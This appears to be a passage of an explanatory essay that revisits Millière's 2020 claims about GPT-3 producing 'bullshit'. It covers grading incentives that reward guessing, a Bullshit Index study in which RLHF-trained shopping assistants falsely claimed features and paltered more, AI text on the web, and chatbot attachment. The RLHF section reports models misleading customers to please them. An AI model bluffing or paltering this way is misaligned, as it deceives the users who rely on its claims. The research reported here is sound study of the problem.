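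Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects people with their dates of birth. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. When a base model doesn't know a birthday, it still produces a plausible date, as the tour guide produced a plausible weight limit.

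Some evidence points the other way. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research showing that models' internal activations, and their replies to questions about their own answers, help predict whether those answers are accurate and how uncertain the models are. When Marcus and Davis rewrote the grape-juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They took this as a sign of unreliability, since a user can't know in advance which wording will work. But it also suggests that GPT-3 had picked up something relevant to the answer and had not used it the first time.

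None of this refutes the charge of bullshit. The tour guide could have read the weight limit that morning and still not care about it. Internal signals of truth show that a model could be accurate more often than it is. Whether the model is indifferent to the truth depends on how closely its statements follow those signals.

### Models trained for approval

Kalai and colleagues argue that, in the further training that turns base models into chatbots, the usual way of grading models encourages them to bluff. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score −0.5 on average, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the main tests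 to stop penalising honest uncertainty, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh all the others.

To illustrate the problem, Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This is closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit than anything GPT-3 did as a base model. Frankfurt thought bullshit was more like bluffing than lying, and a chatbot that answers a direct question at least appears to be informing someone.

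Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference itself. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it "believes", meaning the probability it gives to a statement's being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. If μ₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model asserts, μ₀ the average belief in those that it denies, σ the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and s the share of statements it asserts, then:

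r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(s(1 − s))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between belief and assertion. Suppose a model believes four statements to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01, because a consistent liar's assertions also depend on its beliefs. If it asserts only the first and the last, its average belief is the same for the statements it asserts and those it denies, so r is zero and the index is 1. A model that sincerely believes something false can still get a low score, so the index separates bullshit from honest error as well as from lying. The formula gives no answer for a model that asserts everything, like a salesman who says yes to every question, because there is then no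 μ₀.

The main experiment put models in the role of a shopping assistant. The customer could see only the prices and wanted a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the matter open, which made 3,600 scenarios in all. Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models, from Meta, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In this case the training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the results were:

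| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed, rather than confusing it about the facts. The pattern resembles Frankfurt's worry that bullshitting erodes the habit of attending to how things are, except that these models had some such habit to begin with. They may not have been base models like GPT-3, so the figures from before RLHF don't estimate how GPT-3 would have behaved.

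Liang and colleagues also used another AI model to look for particular kinds of bullshit in the answers. The most damaging was paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a fund's salesman praises its past returns and leaves out the risks. After RLHF, the assistant paltered more often, and the estimated harm to the customer's choice from each such answer nearly doubled. But paltering, as in the example of the minister with the ambulances, requires some attention to what is true. So the study counts both indifference to truth and a more calculated way of misleading people as bullshit, and only its index measures indifference separately. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. Human judges hardly agreed with one another about which answers contained bullshit, although the AI judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

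These were small models, and the effect depended heavily on what the training rewarded. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training increased paltering by about 8%, compared with 58% in the shop. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and related methods have also reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can reward accuracy when they can recognise it. The customers in the shop could see only the price, so a false yes could please them as much as a true one.

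## What the essay predicted for online talk, chatbots and student essays

In Nautilus, Millière worried less about any single falsehood from GPT-3 than about what cheap, fluent text produced without regard for truth could do "on a large scale". He expected machine text to fill the internet with noise, and people to start dismissing one another as machines. He also thought people would treat chatbots as persons and students would hand in essays they hadn't written. He presented most of this as possible and gave no dates, so these are warnings more than forecasts. He was more confident that similar models would become widely available, which happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

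### Machine text on the web

Millière asked readers to imagine that any comment on Twitter or Reddit, or any news article shared on Facebook, had "a non-trivial probability" of being written entirely by an algorithm. He set aside propaganda, the obvious danger in 2020. Text that cost almost nothing to produce and that readers couldn't filter out would do harm even if nobody intended it.

Millière's evidence that readers couldn't filter out machine-written text came partly from OpenAI. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. A program selected the outputs to prevent cherry-picking. About 80 members of the US public then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article they saw. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 86%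 when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model. A test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. Accuracy on individual GPT-3 articles ranged from 61% for a garbled story about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo to 12% for one about a split in the United Methodist Church, which most of those who gave a verdict thought a person had written.

Millière's other example was a self-help post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", which reached the top of Hacker News that summer. Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, wrote the headline and introduction, asked a PhD student who had access to GPT-3 to run them through it, and posted the best of several outputs under a pen name. Millière wrote that "hardly anyone suspected the hoax".

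TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that the post fooled people as thoroughly as that suggests. Only one of the 22 comment threads under the post endorsed its points. In most of the others, users shared their own experiences of being unproductive, so the 198 votes may have been for the topic, which Porr had chosen. Several commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author. Porr told readers afterwards that he had picked self-help because GPT-3 is better at emotive language than at logic. The episode shows that a machine could start a popular discussion, which is a weaker result than passing for a good writer.

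The Guardian's op-ed by GPT-3 is weaker evidence still, because its editors assembled it from paragraphs of several outputs. Millière quoted their remark that editing it was "no different to editing a human op-ed", but few human contributors would let an editor choose among several drafts of every paragraph. Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian's opinion editor, said in Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece* that GPT-3 could offer an interesting voice, but that an ordinary news article still needs someone to interview people.

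Six years after the essay, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used one of the same detectors but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026.

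Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies treat the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, catches a share c of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, then:

true share of AI pages = (f − e) / (c − e)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector flags 10% of all pages, catches 40% of the AI ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The true share of AI pages would then be about 23%. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of flagged pages without correcting it. Visokay and colleagues corrected it with a much more elaborate model than this example, allowing error rates to vary by language and type of site. Their estimate is therefore better, though it depends on how well they know those error rates.

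The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the firm Graphite, which put AI's share of new English-language articles at about half and found that it had stopped growing in early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the web as a whole has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

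AI text's share of the whole web can keep rising while its share of new pages stays flat. If new pages replace a share r of the web each year, and a share n of those pages is AI text, then the overall share s rises by r(n − s). With n at 50%, s at 24% and r at, say, 30%, that is 7.8 percentage points in a year. This doesn't explain why the rise has sped up, since it should slow down as s approaches n. But Graphite counted only articles and lists, and AI's share of other kinds of new page may still be growing.

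However, people don't usually read random pages. About four-fifths of the increase came from the sites that others link to least, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. AI text had reached 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most connected, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed AI use, mostly in small local papers. That is surely a non-trivial probability, so this part of Millière's scenario has come true, although many of these texts are partly human.

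There is less evidence for social media. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found that machine text was marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. They counted only comments of at least 250 tokens that their detector rated almost certain to be machine-written, so they probably missed a good deal, and their results don't cover one-line replies. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that machine-written comments did not increase faster in communities where people seek information than in comparison communities. This doesn't rule out an increase in both.

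*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. It found signs that the growth of AI text makes the web more uniform in meaning and more cheerful, but no statistically significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate. That doesn't prove there is no effect on accuracy, but it counts against the expectation of a flood of bullshit, unless the human text that AI displaced was no more reliable.

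Machine text has also reached scientific publishing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people try to pass off AI text as their own in professional settings, and that such text is already affecting the criteria people apply to scientific papers on AI. The likely motive is that AI text is easy to produce and can speed up a career, which fits Millière's scenario because it involves no wish to do harm.

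In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Rini predicted that bots would echo people's worries back to them and onward "into the next deluge of training data", a consequence Millière's essay doesn't mention. Visokay and colleagues now raise the same point about the web. It is a main source of training text for new models, so these models can pick up the conventions and style of earlier ones.

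### Accusing people of being machines

Millière thought the mere possibility of artificial bullshit could spoil conversations between real people. People could accuse someone of being a computer instead of answering what they said, a move he called *reductio ad machinam*. He feared this would undermine "free human speech online". The move requires very few actual bots, because the accusation only has to be plausible.

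Dismissing an argument because a machine may have written it is a fallacy. If someone points out that a proposed tax would cost more to collect than it raises, the point is just as good or bad whoever made it. But much online talk is testimony. When a commenter says that a drug gave them headaches, it matters a great deal whether a person took the drug. The suspicion that a commenter is a machine is therefore sometimes reasonable, which makes it more useful to people who raise it in bad faith.

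Khoo argued that the law should restrict bots in order to protect free speech. He denied that a bot's output is speech, since a bot has no thoughts that it means to share. The person who runs the bot might still object that the law is taking away a megaphone. Khoo replied that free speech matters because open discussion is our best way of finding the truth together, and discussion works only if people can make sincere claims and get a serious hearing. He said that crowds of bots defeat this purpose when they derail discussion. He accepted that the same reasoning would allow limits on political spending, contrary to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*.

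Khoo's premise also supports Millière's worry. In one of Khoo's examples of a broken marketplace of ideas, people exclude certain voices because of false beliefs about them, and the false belief that someone is a bot would be a very effective reason to exclude them. But Khoo's remedy runs into the problem that Millière identified, because whoever enforces a rule against bots has to tell them from people, and each person mistaken for a bot is silenced, this time by law.

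Rini, by contrast, expected that people who got what they wanted from a stranger online wouldn't bother to check whether a human had supplied it, since most such exchanges are brief and practical. She was troubled by the thought of writing for readers who neither know nor care whether "there is any 'you' at all". She and Millière both assumed that readers will be unable to tell humans from machines, but if people stop caring, they have little reason to accuse anyone.

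Some evidence fits Rini's expectations. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on machine-written and human comments within the same community and month, and found that the machine-written ones did about as well, and in a few cases better. Porr's readers also behaved as Rini expected when they downvoted a commenter who correctly suspected GPT-3. Neither case shows whether people didn't notice that a machine had written the text or didn't care. After Porr confessed, another user suggested that he had written the post himself and was only pretending that GPT-3 had.

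Many accusations will probably be wrong. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that people tend to think a human wrote a text if it is more grammatical and uses shorter words and more common word pairs, but in the research it describes, all of these features were more typical of machines. Popular signs of AI writing are not much more reliable. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes have become about twice as common on recent web pages since 2023, but they warn that people use them too.

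If machine comments are rare, even a fairly perceptive reader will mostly accuse humans. If 50 of 1,000 comments are by machines, a reader who suspects 70% of the machine comments and 30% of the human ones will suspect 35 machine comments and 285 human ones, so 89% of the suspicions will be false. If half the comments were by machines, the figure would be 30%. In the Reddit study, communities devoted to discussion had less machine text than other types of community, with a peak of 1.28% in r/politics. People have the most to gain from discrediting an opponent when they are arguing, and if readers in those communities had suspected comments at the same rates as the reader above, nearly all their accusations would have been against humans.

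This calculation gives the odds that a suspicion is wrong, but not how often people voice suspicions or how many writers stop writing as a result. Millière's prediction about free speech is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. He also assumed that the author is either a person or a computer. Many people now write a text and have AI revise it, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that such revision significantly changes what the text means. Someone accused of being a machine may have to admit that AI wrote some of the wording, even though the opinion is their own.

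### Chatbots as persons

Millière expected people to get attached to programs like GPT-3 because they had already done so with a much cruder one. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum's team built at MIT in the 1960s, picked out keywords in what a user typed and replied with lines from a script. If a user typed "I am unhappy", such a program might ask how long they had been unhappy. A long enough conversation would reveal how simple the program was, yet some users thought that ELIZA understood them, and Weizenbaum wrote a book to warn against the illusion. Millière thought the warning was more urgent for GPT-3 because it was far more capable. He mentioned Replika, a company already working on AI companions, and wondered how such companions would affect people when social media had already been making users more isolated.

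Shevlin had reached a similar view in the symposium after his conversation with the simulated Terry Pratchett. He thought it was "a matter of when, not if" people would develop lasting affection for such systems, and he expected some to pursue friendships or love affairs with them and perhaps to demand rights on their behalf. He also observed that knowing how GPT-3 works does not prevent such feelings, since he had felt obliged to comfort it even though he knew he was talking to a program. If he is right, a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine will correct their beliefs but have little effect on their feelings.

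A case of the stronger reaction, believing that someone is there, made the news less than two years later. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (July 2022) mentions that a chatbot called LaMDA had apparently convinced a Google engineer that it was sentient. The engineer presumably knew more about such software than most of ELIZA's users did.

By 2026 about half of US adults said they used chatbots and 24% said they used them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. These figures measure use rather than attachment, since someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe every evening without becoming attached to it. But the way current systems talk probably encourages attachment. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit conveyed more warmth and respect for the other person, which they describe as typical of AI assistants. They also found very little machine text in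 communities for people in distress, such as r/SuicideWatch, but this finding covers only public posts, not private conversations with companion chatbots.

So the prediction has come true for some people, and the cases of Shevlin and the engineer show that expertise offers little protection. Millière's question about isolation is harder to answer. A survey showing that users of AI companions are lonelier than other people would not settle it, because lonely people may be more likely to seek a companion. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion or not, and follow them long enough to see what happened to their friendships.

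### Student essays

To support his last prediction, Millière used an online service built on GPT-3 to produce a philosophical essay about GPT-3, choosing among the results of several trials. Several colleagues commented that it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate and "even get a pretty decent grade". Nobody seems to have marked it blind among real student essays, so this is an informal opinion of one selected text. That was still enough for his purpose, because a student who wants to cheat can also try several times and submit the best attempt.

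Millière concluded that language models might soon be "to essays as calculators are to arithmetic". Students could use them to cheat unless teachers set homework that artificial bullshit couldn't help with, and he didn't see how teachers could guarantee that. In July 2020, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* already listed homework cheating among the likely uses of GPT-3. A reader of the symposium pointed out that students could already buy essays from poorly paid ghostwriters, and that software would make essays affordable for almost everyone. This reader advised teachers to consider replacing take-home essays with work that is harder to fake, such as video essays and in-class assignments.

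Like a calculator, GPT-3 let a student produce the required result without the skill that the exercise was meant to build. But the comparison is misleading in that a calculator's answers are correct, whereas GPT-3's needed checking, and a student who can't write the essay is badly placed to check it. A language model also leaves the student less to do, since they can paste in the question, while someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum will solve the problem.

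The technical part of the prediction came true before ChatGPT existed. *The Automatic C*, a July 2022 post on a blog about academic writing, cites a ZDNet report from more than a year earlier that AI could write a passing college paper in 20 minutes. The post's title suggests that the grade was about a C.

We can't tell from a program's ability to write a passing paper how many students hand one in, or what they fail to learn by doing so. Millière's comparison with calculators also leaves out a more promising use of language models. Students can ask them to explain a mistake or set practice questions, which a calculator can't do.

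His essay also didn't anticipate assistants that look things up. GPT-3 in 2020 wrote from its training alone, so a teacher could have caught many of its fabrications by asking for quotations with page numbers. Current assistants can search the web, read documents and cite them. They still make mistakes, but they can help with assignments that require real sources or concern last week's news. Having students write in class, as the symposium's reader suggested, is a more durable answer because it doesn't depend on the software's limitations.
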